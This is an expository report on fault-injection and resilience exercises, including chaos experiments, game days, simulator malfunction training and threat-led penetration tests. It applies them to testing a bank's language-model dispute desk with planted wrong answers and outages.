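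Real models' errors are correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. On the Colombian legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

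Independent stand-ins would therefore make cross-checking look too effective. A customer who doubts one bank's answer and asks a second would get a correct reply 85% of the time. With a shared stand-in, the second bank may well repeat the mistake, and the customer would take that as confirmation. Bank staff could be misled in the same way if they compared answers with other banks. Complaints would also reach every bank in the same hour, and the banks would all be calling the same provider.

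Giving every bank the same stand-in has the opposite weakness, because no bank then has a sound model whose answers could expose the error. The regulator can avoid both problems by assigning stand-ins according to the banks' actual contracts. Banks that rent from the same provider would get the same stand-in, and banks with another provider would keep their normal model or get a stand-in from a different model family.

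## Chaos experiments, game days and provider-run outage tests

Organisers who have a proxy or stand-in model to supply the fault must also choose a format. They can inject the fault for a small share of users and compare the results with those of other users, or they can gather a team and see how people cope. Internet companies have used both formats for many years, mostly with crashed servers and slow connections.

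### The parts of a chaos experiment

Chaos engineering means experimenting on running software to find out whether it can withstand faults. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017), written by engineers at the video service Netflix, which did much to define the practice, divides an experiment into four steps. Engineers first choose a measurable output to represent the service's steady state, then hypothesise that it will stay the same in a control group and an experimental group of users. Next, they introduce a fault modelled on a real event, but only in the experimental group, and finally they look for a difference between the groups, which would disprove the hypothesis. Keeping the groups small limits how many customers the experiment can harm.

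Netflix's main measure of steady state is the number of videos that customers start per second. It follows a regular daily pattern, so engineers can spot unusual values, and it drops when people cannot watch. Processor load would be a worse choice because it can rise without any customer noticing.

Ordinary fault injection usually takes place on a test system. Zhang, Morin and colleagues (2018) write in *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* that chaos engineering differs mainly in that it happens in production, on the live service. This gives engineers real traffic and a full-sized system, but it risks corrupted data, worse service and lost money.

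Three other formats resemble a chaos experiment, and companies often combine them.

| Format | What it asks | What the organisers do | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaos experiment | Does the service stay normal when one part fails? | Inject a fault for one small group and compare it with another | Nobody, if the hypothesis holds |
| Game day | Can a team notice, diagnose and repair a real fault? | Cause the fault during a scheduled session | The team, with its usual alarms and procedures |
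| Disaster-recovery test | Can the organisation restore its service and data after a major loss? | Shut down a database or data centre | Operations staff and often other departments |
| Load test | How much traffic can the service handle? | Send heavy traffic without a fault | Usually nobody |

A load test can run inside a chaos experiment. In Microsoft's Chaos Studio, for example, users can start heavy traffic, inject a fault and then stop both. A team should also run the same traffic without the fault, or it won't know whether the traffic or the fault slowed the service down. Some teams at Microsoft routinely run a workload once as a baseline and again with faults.

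### How Netflix compared two small groups

Netflix's early tool Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines, the rented computers that run its services. It runs only during office hours, when engineers can respond. Netflix meant it to push engineers to design services that survive the loss of any one machine, and Basiri and colleagues report that engineers came to do this routinely. Once a month, a larger exercise called Chaos Kong simulates the loss of a whole region of Amazon's cloud. Netflix cannot switch off an Amazon region, so its engineers redirect customers to other regions as if one had failed.

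A later system, the Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP), runs controlled comparisons. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an engineer diverts 0.3% of traffic for 30 minutes, half to a control group and half to a group in which one internal service always fails.

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) gives a fuller example, using Netflix's "bookmarks" service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching. The hypothesis is that people can still watch videos when the service fails, even if they have to find their place again. ChAP makes two small copies of the group of servers that calls the bookmarks service. If the original group has 180 servers, each copy has two. ChAP then randomly assigns 1% of users to each copy and labels all their requests so that they reach the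 right servers. For users assigned to the experimental copy, the label also makes every call to the bookmarks service fail.

The control group needs its own copy because a small, newly started group of servers may behave differently from a large one. Comparing the experimental users with everyone else would mix that difference with the effect of the fault. ChAP counts successful and failed video starts in both groups every second, because Netflix's usual measurements arrive about five minutes late. It stops the experiment automatically if the harm is excessive. Experiments run only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., and together they can affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region.

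ChAP found timeouts that engineers had set wrongly and services that mattered more than their owners had thought. In one experiment, it delayed calls by about 900 milliseconds. The calling program had a limited number of threads, each able to wait for only one call at a time. Soon all of them were waiting, so the program rejected new calls and served a substitute response instead. With Netflix's default of ten threads, this delay would limit a program to about 11 calls a second. The solution was to shorten the timeout.

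ChAP could inject errors and delays but not wrong content. One experiment showed that Netflix could cope when a particular service returned errors, but an incident followed in which all of that service's servers were missing from the internal directory, a different fault from the one tested. Problems confined to a rare brand of television could disappear in the overall figures. Error counts were noisy because a single device could fail repeatedly, so the engineers had to raise the threshold for the automatic stop substantially. Few teams used ChAP regularly when they had to design their own experiments, so the central team began to generate experiments automatically.

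### Game days test the people as well

Jesse Robbins, who had trained as a firefighter, designed Amazon's GameDay in the early 2000s, before Chaos Monkey existed. Staff usually had a few months' notice of an exercise, but they did not know which data centre would go down or exactly when. Robbins' team then cut the power. For one exercise, he scripted a fire to the minute and had callers pose as facilities staff giving updates. The fire was fictional, like an inject in a functional exercise, but the servers really were off. Sometimes the outage also disabled the monitoring tools that should have reported it.

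Google's site reliability engineers founded a similar programme, Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), in 2006. It began with role-playing, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, and grew into a company-wide exercise lasting several days. *Weathering the Unexpected*, Google's account of the programme, describes engineers breaking live systems while the organisers keep key experts and managers from taking part, to see whether anyone else can do their jobs.

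Many of the weaknesses DiRT exposed were in procedures. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. The next time, more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40. During a simulated power cut, a data centre needed a large amount of diesel, and nobody there knew where to find the emergency spending procedure. An employee offered to put a six-figure sum on a personal credit card. A chaos experiment that measured only video starts or error rates would not have revealed these problems.

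DiRT has rules to limit the damage. A technical team reviews every test, each test needs a plan for reversing it, and a command centre watches them all. A service can be exempt if its owners already know it would fail, but they cannot claim a pass in advance. Even so, DiRT has caused accidental outages and sometimes a loss of revenue. In one exercise, the fault also took down Google's paging system, and thousands of delayed alerts later arrived at once, leaving engineers unable to tell which were real.

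It is less clear how well such exercises prepare people for the confusion of a real failure. A writer at Kitchen Soap (2011), a blog on running web services, argued that GameDay drills do not put the same mental load on engineers as a real failure. Participants know that an exercise is coming, and the organisers choose a fault they can imagine. The finding about the conference line does not depend on stress, but a good diagnosis during a game day is weaker evidence that the team would manage in a real incident.

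### Outages that providers impose on their customers

The organisers of a game day disrupt their own service. A provider can also disrupt a service that others depend on, as Google did with Chubby. Chubby lets programs on different machines agree which of them may use a shared resource. Its global outages were so rare that other teams at Google built services that could not work without it, and those services failed when Chubby did.

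Google's engineers therefore decided that Chubby should meet its availability target without greatly exceeding it. If real failures have not used up the downtime that the target allows in a quarter, they take the system down on purpose. Google's account does not give Chubby's target. A target of 99.95%, which Google's *Service Level Objectives* gives for one of its cloud products, would allow about 65 minutes of downtime in 90 days, so after five minutes of real failures the engineers could take the system down for another hour. Google also suggests slowing some requests, or designing a service so that it is no faster when demand is low, to keep users from relying on better performance than they were promised.

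A brownout is a similar measure for an interface that the provider will soon retire. The provider makes it return errors for a scheduled period, such as an hour, and then restores it. Customers who missed the retirement notice find out while they still have time to move.

Both methods work because they expose dependencies that nobody has recorded. An outage also breaks connections that engineers don't know about and so couldn't list in an inventory. Google once shut down a network in São Paulo and found that its links in Mexico had stopped working, a connection nobody had known about. Regular outages also reveal new dependencies soon after someone creates them, when they are easier to remove.

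Paying customers have stronger grounds to object to a planned outage than Chubby's users, who were colleagues, because the provider is withholding a service it has sold and the customers' own customers are also harmed. The outage may come at a busy time, and it affects customers who have prepared as well as those who have not. DiRT can exempt a service that its owners know would fail, but a shared outage can't exempt individual customers unless the provider builds a way to do so. Advance notice reduces the harm but also weakens the test, because a customer can add staff for an hour without reducing its dependence on the service.

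Planned outages of AI models would add little at present. Chubby was a problem because it almost never failed, but Claude's API already fails for hours every quarter. A brownout before a model is retired would be more useful. The provider could send the old model's traffic to its successor for an hour, and customers would find out which of their prompts work only with the old model. Some customers would get wrong answers during that hour, so the provider should let customers opt out or choose the time.

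### What managed fault-injection services offered in 2026

Cloud customers can rent tools that deliberately cause faults in the servers they use. Fault Injection Service, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, runs experiments from templates that specify a target, a fault and usually a duration. Its listed actions include stopping virtual machines, overloading processors, dropping network traffic and making a database switch to its backup. An experiment can also check whether chosen alarms have gone off. AWS (2025) later added ready-made scenarios for partial failures, such as a slowdown in one part of a region. It describes partial failures as more common than complete outages and harder to detect.

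None of the listed actions targets a hosted language model, and the general API-error faults work only for Amazon's virtual-machine service. A bank can still imitate some model failures. One action delays traffic from its programs to a chosen domain name, such as the model provider's. If the bank's gateway runs on AWS Lambda, another can replace the status code, for example with a 429. Neither can change a figure in the model's answer, such as 120 days to 60. The list covers "common actions" and omits a storage-delay fault that AWS (2025) announced in September, so a fault for hosted models could be missing too.

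In July 2026 Microsoft released a preview of a new version of Azure Chaos Studio, with scenarios for the loss of a data-centre zone, a failed sign-in service and a flood of database requests after a cache is emptied. Microsoft's *Proving application resilience on Azure with Chaos Studio* notes that these scenarios apply to AI applications too, because they depend on the same databases and networks as other software. Faults specific to AI, including token limits and changes in a model's behaviour under load, were planned but not yet available. The preview also has an option that lets AI agents start a scenario without human approval. Microsoft's older advice to restrict who can inject faults is a good reason to leave that option off.

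AWS and Microsoft both host language models for customers, but neither of these descriptions includes a built-in way to make a hosted model's answers worse. A bank that wants wrong answers in an exercise has to use its own proxy or stand-in model.

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* advises teams with AI agents to run fault experiments at least monthly and hold a game day every quarter. For each scenario, it says the team should write down beforehand which fallback should start, how much loss of function is acceptable and how long recovery should take. AWS gives no data to support the monthly figure, and it sells a tool for running these experiments. Frequent tests still make sense, because a prompt or model may change several times between annual exercises.

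Google engineer Yury Niño presented a design for testing a bank's conversational agent in Google's *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026). The method first identifies losses the bank cannot accept, then chooses faults that could cause them. One experiment delays calls to the bank's systems by five seconds under heavy traffic. The experiment fails if the customer sees a timeout and the bank has not processed the transaction. The bank should also test the case where the payment goes through despite the timeout and a retry would duplicate it. The design's success criterion, that everything "works well", also needs a numerical threshold. Niño's slides include no measurements from the experiment.

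### What carries over to language models

Errors and delays carry over easily. The dispute desk could make 1% of its model calls time out and use the share of completed conversations as its steady state. Answer quality is harder to use as a steady state because somebody has to judge whether each answer is right.

Netflix's small groups then become a disadvantage. At the desk, a 1% group contains only ten conversations an hour. That is enough to notice that the model has stopped answering, but detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% takes about 680 graded answers per group, as it does when checking a stand-in.

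| Experimental group | Conversations an hour | Time to reach 680 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of customers | 10 | 68 hours, or nearly six working days |
| 5% of customers | 50 | 13.6 hours |
| Half of the scripted customers on a test copy | 500 | 82 minutes |

With real customers, either version would cause about 34 extra wrong outcomes (5% of 680). An automatic stop would prevent few of them because the evidence would arrive too late.

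Quicker measures can be misleading. A customer who is wrongly told that the deadline has passed may end the conversation at once, and the desk would count the conversation as completed. If enough customers did this, the desk would seem to be working faster. Scripted disputes with known answers avoid this problem because a program can grade them immediately.

Basiri and colleagues want experiments in production even when a company can build a full test copy, because a copy always differs from the live service. But AWS tells customers to run fault experiments on agents outside production. For the dispute desk, the choice should depend on the type of fault. A brief error that triggers a well-tested fallback does a customer little harm, and testing it on the live service may reveal a wrong setting that the copy lacks. A wrong deadline can make a customer lose a valid claim, and a small live experiment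 would take days to measure its effect. The bank should inject wrong answers only into the test copy.

Even a perfect copy leaves out the other customers of a shared model. The bank can degrade the answers it receives, but only the provider can degrade them for everyone, so the bank cannot find out whether its backup provider would cope if hundreds of companies switched to it in the same ten minutes. Netflix had the same difficulty with Amazon's regions and simulated the shared failure instead. The bank can do the same, for example by limiting the backup to half its normal capacity.

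### A game day at the dispute desk

In the following invented game day, a bank starts by simulating an outage similar to one on 29 May 2026. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes more than seven hours in which requests to its Azure OpenAI service failed intermittently, returned server errors or took longer than usual. Microsoft did not publish the failure rate, so the bank sets it at 30%.

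The second fault is in the backup model. On the test copy, the organisers have given it an old version of the bank's rules, with a 60-day limit. This could easily happen in reality, because people seldom check instructions that are rarely used. Participants know the date of the exercise but don't know about either fault, and all customers are scripted.

| Time | What the organisers do | What they expect of the team |
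|---|---|---|
| 08:30 | Explain how anyone can stop the exercise and how they will announce a real incident | Everyone knows that a real incident takes priority |
| 09:00 | Run the proxy without changing anything | The desk shows its normal error rate, delays and accuracy |
| 10:00 | Make 30% of calls to the main model fail with a server error and delay the rest by five seconds | An alarm within five minutes and a switch to the backup within 15 |
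| 11:00 | Keep the first fault running while the backup quotes 60 days | A reviewer reports the wrong limit, and staff take over the disputes |
| 12:00 | Declare the most experienced engineer unreachable | Someone else finds the procedure and has the authority to use it |
| 13:00 | End the first fault and leave the old rules in place | The team returns to the main model and corrects the backup's rules |
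| 14:00 | Go through the timeline with the team | Every weakness gets an owner and a date for repair |

The first fault will look milder than it is. With up to three independent attempts per call, only 2.7% of calls fail for good, but those failures still affect about 10% of conversations. The retries also raise traffic from 4,000 to 5,560 calls an hour, which an engineer who looks only at the traffic graph may mistake for a rush of customers. The delay adds at least 20 seconds to every conversation that finishes.

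If the team has not switched to the backup by 11:00, a controller tells it to, so that the exercise reaches the second fault, which is that every limit the backup quotes is wrong. Reviewers read 20 conversations an hour, so they should see the first wrong limit within a few minutes. If none of them has reported it by noon, they may not be checking limits, or they may have assumed that the switch solved the problem. They are unlikely to have missed the fault by chance.

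The organisers should repeat the two faults after the repairs. They can move the outdated rule to another subject, such as the refund limit, to see whether reviewers now check the backup's answers or have only learned to look for "60 days".

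## Malfunction training in flight and nuclear control-room simulators

The bank repeats its game day with a different outdated rule because reviewers may learn to spot "60 days" without learning to check answers. Airlines and nuclear plants, which have trained crews on simulated malfunctions for decades, have the same problem. Researchers have tested how well this training prepares pilots for failures they have not seen before.

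### How an instructor causes a malfunction

A full simulator is a copy of a cockpit or control room whose controls and instruments are wired to a computer that calculates how the real aircraft or reactor would respond to each action. An instructor at a separate console picks a malfunction from a library and sets how severe it is, how quickly it develops and what triggers it. The trigger can be a time, a speed, an altitude or something the crew does.

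*Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) gives the settings for two test flights in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft. These settings are much like the fault specification for the dispute desk.

| Malfunction | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Right engine loses power | Aircraft reaches 55 knots during take-off | Thrust falls to 40% over 20 seconds |
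| Left engine falters | Aircraft climbs to 490 feet | Power dips for three seconds, then returns |
| Rudder weakens | Pilot comes out of the turn to fly back past the runway | Rudder keeps 20% of its effect |
| Airspeed indicator reads low (second flight) | Aircraft leaves the ground | The reading drifts from the true speed by one knot per second |

The last malfunction resembles a value fault, since the aircraft flies normally and only the reading is wrong. Pilots could detect the error by comparing the reading with the aircraft's pitch, its response to the controls or its speed over the ground. The researchers had told them to call out any problem as soon as they noticed it, but one pilot never identified the faulty indicator, and the others took about two minutes on average.

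Instructors can combine misleading instruments with other trouble. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a scenario in which ice blocks the tubes that measure airspeed, the automatic flight system drops out and a stall indication appears for a moment. (In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.)

The instructor can freeze the simulation to explain something, or return it to an earlier point and let the crew try again. In a debrief after the session, the crew learns what the instructor did and compares it with what they thought was happening.

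### Why engine failures moved out of the aircraft

Airlines used to practise engine failures in flight. An instructor pulled back the throttle of a working engine, and the trainee had to fly on the others. This was almost perfectly realistic, but a mistake could kill everyone on board.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Delta Air Lines, Inc., DC-8, N802E, Kenner, Louisiana* (1967) describes one such flight. Shortly after midnight on 30 March 1967, a captain in training was approaching New Orleans with two of the DC-8's four engines at idle. He had almost 17,000 flying hours, but only 15 in a DC-8. The instructor lowered the landing flaps too early, which increased drag. The trainee raised the nose when he should have added power, and the speed fell to about 136 knots. When he finally applied power to the two right engines, the aircraft swung left and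 rolled out of control. The crash killed all six people on board and 13 on the ground.

The NTSB found nothing wrong with the aircraft. It blamed both pilots' use of the controls and the instructor's supervision. The instructor had told the trainee that the speed was too low, but he did not take over, probably because he trusted a colleague of nearly equal rank. An abort criterion, such as a minimum speed, would have required him to take control however much he trusted the trainee.

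A real failure can also coincide with the simulated one. In July 1969, a TWA crew in New Jersey was practising with one engine of a Boeing 707 at idle when a hydraulic pipe broke. At low speed, with uneven thrust and no hydraulic power for the rudder, the pilots lost control, and all five people on board died. An industry task group later estimated that wrong responses to engine malfunctions caused an average of two training accidents a year.

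Engine failures were nevertheless among the last exercises to move from aircraft to simulators. According to FAA's *Use of Aircraft Simulators for Pilot Training and Proficiency Checks* (1961), a proposal from the US aviation regulator, airlines had been able to conduct most of a captain's regular check in a simulator since 1954. At every check, captains still had to take off and land a real aircraft with a failed engine. The regulator allowed wider use of simulators in 1970 (FAA, 1996). In 1980 it let airlines with sufficiently advanced simulators use them for up to 100% of some required training and checking (FAA, *Flight Simulation Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use*).

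The accidents were a strong reason for the move, but the FAA attributes the 1980 change to better simulators, and the NTSB's report on the Delta crash made no recommendation about simulators. Simulators also had a benefit besides safety. In the 1980 rule, the FAA argued that they could train crews in more depth than an aircraft could. In a simulator, an instructor can make an engine fail at the worst possible moment or let a trainee's mistake play out.

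### Airline rules and the lesson of Three Mile Island

An airline captain in the United States has to pass a proficiency check every year, with either a second check or an approved simulator course about six months later. The required content changes as accidents reveal gaps. In 2013 the FAA adopted new training requirements on stalls and other losses of control, then had to revise its simulator standards so that airlines could provide the training.

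Nuclear operators in the United States also train regularly in simulators, largely because of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. An indicator light suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only the electrical signal to the valve, not its position. The water level rose in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, even as the pressure fell. The operators had learned to avoid overfilling this tank, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

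The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the accident for President Carter, found that the operators' training simulator could not show the level rising while the pressure fell. Their simulator training had also not covered accidents with several failures. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators had also cut back the emergency water, but the simulator still did not include this failure.

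In 1982 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set requirements for simulator training, and the NRC's 1987 rules made simulators a standard part of operator testing. Today an operator's requalification programme repeats at least every two years and includes a written examination and an annual operating test. Crews practise events ranging from a loss of coolant to a failed nuclear instrument, normally on a simulator of their own plant's control room.

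ANSI/ANS-3.5, the industry standard for nuclear control-room simulators, covers both how a simulator looks and how it behaves. In steady operation, its readings must match the plant's within set tolerances. During a malfunction, they must move in the expected direction without breaking physical laws. The simulator must also raise exactly the alarms the plant would raise.

### Fidelity and negative training

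Physical fidelity is how closely a simulator matches the look, sound and feel of the real equipment, and functional fidelity is how closely it matches the equipment's responses. The two can differ widely. In the 2018 experiment, Landman and colleagues used a simulator that had a cockpit styled after a jet airliner and a display like a Boeing 747's, but flew like a small Piper propeller aircraft. No real aircraft has this combination, but the simulator reproduced the effect of unequal thrust, which the pilots were practising how to control.

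For the dispute desk, an exact copy of the reviewers' screen provides physical fidelity. Functional fidelity requires a wrong time limit to have the same consequences as in service, including a later call that corrects it or a customer who complains. The bank needs functional fidelity more, although an unfamiliar screen could show reviewers that they are in an exercise.

A simulator with poor functional fidelity can be worse than no simulator, because a crew may learn habits that are wrong in the real machine, a problem called negative training. Regulators saw this danger in how simulators reproduced stalls. The FAA's 1961 proposal allowed an error of five knots in most airspeeds but only two knots in the gap between the stall warning and the stall, and it never allowed the stall to come before the warning. A pilot who practised with the stall coming first might learn to distrust the warning.

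Landman, Mol and colleagues (2022), in *Negative transfer of training*, tested another possible cause. To practise recovering from a stall, pilots first have to get into one, which usually means ignoring alarms on purpose. Some training experts feared that this would make them slower to respond to real alarms. Forty airline pilots practised for 30 minutes. One group flew into the stalls, ignoring the alarms. The other group started each exercise from a simulation frozen at the moment when they needed to respond.

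Both groups improved, and the researchers did not find the slower responses that the experts had feared. The pilots who had flown past the alarms felt more time pressure in later surprise tests, but they also tended to be better at recognising a stall. The researchers recommend combining the two approaches, using moving situations instead of frozen ones. The experiment had no untrained group, so it did not test whether either kind of training was worse than none.

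Organisers of an AI exercise can create the same conflict by telling reviewers to let a wrong answer through so that the session can reach its next stage. Reviewers must then suppress the response they are supposed to practise. Organisers can avoid this by starting the next stage separately. If a planted fault bypasses the desk's usual alarms, staff may also conclude that alarms are useless, even though a real fault would have set one off.

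### What pilots do when the failure is unfamiliar

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 active airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 responded correctly to emergencies that matched their training. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. They clearly knew the correct responses, so they must have had trouble recognising when to use them or carrying them out when surprised. Geven argued that ordinary drills leave out the recognition step.

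In 2018, Landman and colleagues tried to improve the training. Twenty airline pilots each flew 14 short practice runs with engine and rudder failures, about 30 minutes in all. Ten knew beforehand which failure was coming and repeated nearly identical runs. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the failures and varied details such as timing and wind. At the start of each pair of runs, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong.

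All 20 pilots then flew the first test flight in the table above, which combined a weak engine with a weak rudder. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four landed elsewhere and four lost control. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only ten pilots per group. However, the test came soon after the practice, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts.

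The varied group's advantage was in handling the failure. It was not significantly faster at identifying the failed engine or rudder, or the false airspeed reading, which was unlike anything the pilots had practised. With so few pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Still, it is better evidence that varied practice helps people respond to a fault than that it helps them detect one, and detection is the harder part at the dispute desk.

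More recent work separates startle from surprise, which people often confuse. Startle is a physical stress response to something sudden and threatening, while surprise comes from an event that does not match what a person expected. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 pilots fly eight scenarios, including a lightning strike, a blank main display and a false stall alarm. The pilots also heard a series of numbers and had to click once for odd and twice for even. They took 49 milliseconds longer to respond for each additional point on a five-point startle scale. Surprise had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for startle and for differences between scenarios and pilots.

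These results may have little bearing on wrong answers from a language model, which come with no loud noise or flash. A wrong answer should at most surprise someone who notices it. The number task also measured reaction speed over less than half a minute, but a reviewer who doubts an answer may need ten minutes to confirm that the model is at fault.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) examines a situation closer to the reviewers'. It found that pilots who rely on automation keep their ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, but whether they keep the thinking skills needed for manual flight may depend on how actively they supervise the automation. If the same holds at the bank, a reviewer who merely approves the model's answers could forget how to settle a dispute without it. An exercise should therefore include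 some time in which staff have to do the work themselves.

### What an AI service can borrow

An aircraft simulator is convincing because engineers can check it against flight data. No equation predicts which disputes a language model will get wrong after a faulty update, and there are few recorded incidents to check a prediction against. Even a digital twin, a running copy kept in step with the real service, would lack a validated model of these failures. Exercise organisers can measure how a stand-in model behaves, but they can't show that a real failure would look the same.

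The bank does have one advantage over an airline, because its test copy can run the same application code as the live desk, whereas a flight simulator has to calculate what an aircraft would do. The bank can also check delays and error codes against its own logs. The content of the wrong answers is the weak point, so exercise results are most trustworthy for crashes and timing faults and least trustworthy for value faults.

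Pilots and reactor operators hold licences, have fixed duties and follow written procedures for many malfunctions. An instructor can judge a crew against those procedures, and a pilot who fails a check cannot fly passengers again until the problem is resolved. The dispute desk, by contrast, has no licensed operator. Its engineers, reviewers and managers may disagree about who can turn off the model, and the bank has to settle this before it can fairly fault anyone. It should not use the exercise as a pass-or-fail test of individual reviewers, because nobody has shown that catching planted errors predicts catching real ones. Unexpected faults may also damage staff trust.

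The organisers can use several of the instructor's methods without a licence or a physical model. They can control the onset of the failure, make an indicator misleading, vary the scenario and hold a debrief. They can also freeze the test copy, but this is less useful because customers keep writing during a real failure, and a pause removes some of the pressure that the team needs to practise under.

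The following invented programme applies these methods to four sessions on the test copy. Staff know that sessions take place but not what each one contains.

| Session | What is wrong | Onset | What the staff can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The desk quotes 60 days instead of 120 | Sudden | The accuracy alarm goes off |
| 2 | The desk applies an old refund limit | Over four hours | No alarm, but one scripted customer complains |
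| 3 | Nothing | None | The accuracy alarm goes off by mistake |
| 4 | The backup model uses an old list of excluded purchases | When the team switches to the backup | A dashboard reports that the rules are up to date |

The third session is the equivalent of a false stall alarm and tests whether the team checks some answers before shutting down a healthy service. The fourth imitates the light at Three Mile Island, because the dashboard shows which rules somebody sent to the backup, not which rules the backup is using. The team has to read the backup's answers to find the fault.

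In the debrief, before revealing the fault, the organisers should ask each person what they believed at several points in the exercise. Otherwise people may wrongly remember having suspected it all along. The organisers can then compare these accounts with the log to find out whether the first person to doubt an answer told anyone.

The bank could also test whether varied practice works for its own reviewers by giving half of them sessions like these and the other half repeated sessions with the 60-day limit. Both groups would then face the same new error. If varied practice doubled the share of reviewers who caught it, from 35% to 70%, the bank would need about 28 reviewers per group to detect the difference, according to the formula used earlier to check a stand-in. A bank with fewer reviewers could combine its results with those of other banks.

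## Threat-led penetration tests on live financial systems

In a threat-led penetration test, testers attack a financial firm's live systems for about three months. The staff who defend those systems don't know it is a test, unlike pilots in a simulator or bank staff in a training session. European law requires the most important financial firms to undergo these tests. They are an obvious precedent for making an AI model fail on a live service without warning the staff.

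An ordinary penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, often one tested in isolation. A threat-led test copies the methods of attackers who could plausibly target a particular firm, and covers the firm's people and procedures as well as its software.

### From a British scheme to European law

The UK's financial regulators have run a scheme called CBEST since 2014. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a guide for participants, the regulator can ask a firm to take part, a firm can volunteer, or an incident can prompt a test. In 2018, the European Central Bank (ECB) introduced TIBER-EU, a common framework that authorities could choose to adopt.

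The EU then made the tests compulsory for some firms through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Articles 26 and 27 (on EUR-Lex) set out the main duties, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), in force since July 2025, gives the details. TIBER-EU now serves as a handbook for meeting these duties. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), written for the banks that the ECB supervises directly, stresses that only the two legal texts are binding.

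| Subject | Rule | Legal text |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | At least every three years, though the authority can change the interval | DORA, Article 26(1) |
| Systems | Live systems behind several or all of the firm's critical or important functions | DORA, Article 26(2) |
| Scenarios | At least three | Delegated regulation, Article 10(3) |
| Length of the attack | At least 12 weeks | Delegated regulation, Article 11(5) |
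| Testers | Outside testers only, for banks under direct ECB supervision; other firms can use their own staff with approval, but need outsiders every three tests | DORA, Articles 26(8) and 27(2) |

The rules cover systemically important banks, payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. They also cover the largest trading venues and insurers. An authority can exempt a firm whose importance or risk does not justify a test. The European Commission says it restricted the tests this way because they are complex and risky.

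### The control team

A control team inside the firm plans and supervises the test. The regulation requires firms to keep this team as small as possible and to give its leader enough authority to direct the whole test. The firm's board, the supervising authority, the testers (the red team) and an outside company that researches likely attackers also know about the test. The supervising authority appoints a test manager, who monitors the work and approves the main documents. Everyone else who protects the firm's systems belongs to the blue team and normally learns of the test only when it is over.

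The test is kept secret from security staff because they would be more alert than on a normal day if they expected it. But secrecy is also dangerous, because the blue team may respond as it would to a real attack, for example by disconnecting a payment system. The regulation therefore requires the control team to assess the risk of damage by the blue team.

The control team also has to stop the firm's response from escalating too far. In CBEST, its members come from the top of the firm's chain for reporting security incidents, so they can see an alarm as staff escalate it. The ECB recommends the same arrangement, partly to prevent needless calls to the authorities. If the blue team detects the testers, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret, which the test manager has to approve. If the blue team learns that it is facing a test, the ECB may refuse to certify that the firm has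 met its legal duty.

### From scoping to replay

Preparation starts when the authority notifies the firm, which then has six months to submit a document defining the scope. The firm lists all its critical functions and explains why it has included or left out each one. It also sets provisional "flags", the objectives the testers will try to reach, such as access to a particular database. The board approves the document. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) adds that, before the testers attack, the firm should make sure it can restore the systems from backups.

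Next, the research company studies the firm as an attacker would, which typically takes about four weeks. It looks for leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the firm's own, and details that employees have posted online. It uses these findings to propose scenarios, and the leader of the control team chooses at least three. The chosen scenarios must include a service interruption, data corruption and a leak of confidential information. One scenario may use an invented future threat instead of evidence about current attackers.

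The testers then try to get into the firm's systems, move through them and reach the flags. They report at least weekly to the control team and the test manager. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. This makes the attack less realistic, but real attackers may have many more months to prepare, and without help the testers might never reach the inner defences. The controller in the bank's game day gives similar help by telling a slow team to switch to the backup model.

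After the attack, the control team tells the blue team what happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report. The blue team then writes its own, listing which of the testers' steps it detected, with log entries as evidence. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, both sides replay their actions together. They also hold a joint purple teaming session to explore weaknesses and try things that the testers could not attempt earlier. The ECB made this session compulsory in TIBER-EU to match the new law. Finally, the firm submits a summary and a plan for repairs. The authority certifies that the test met the requirements, but does not pass or fail the firm.

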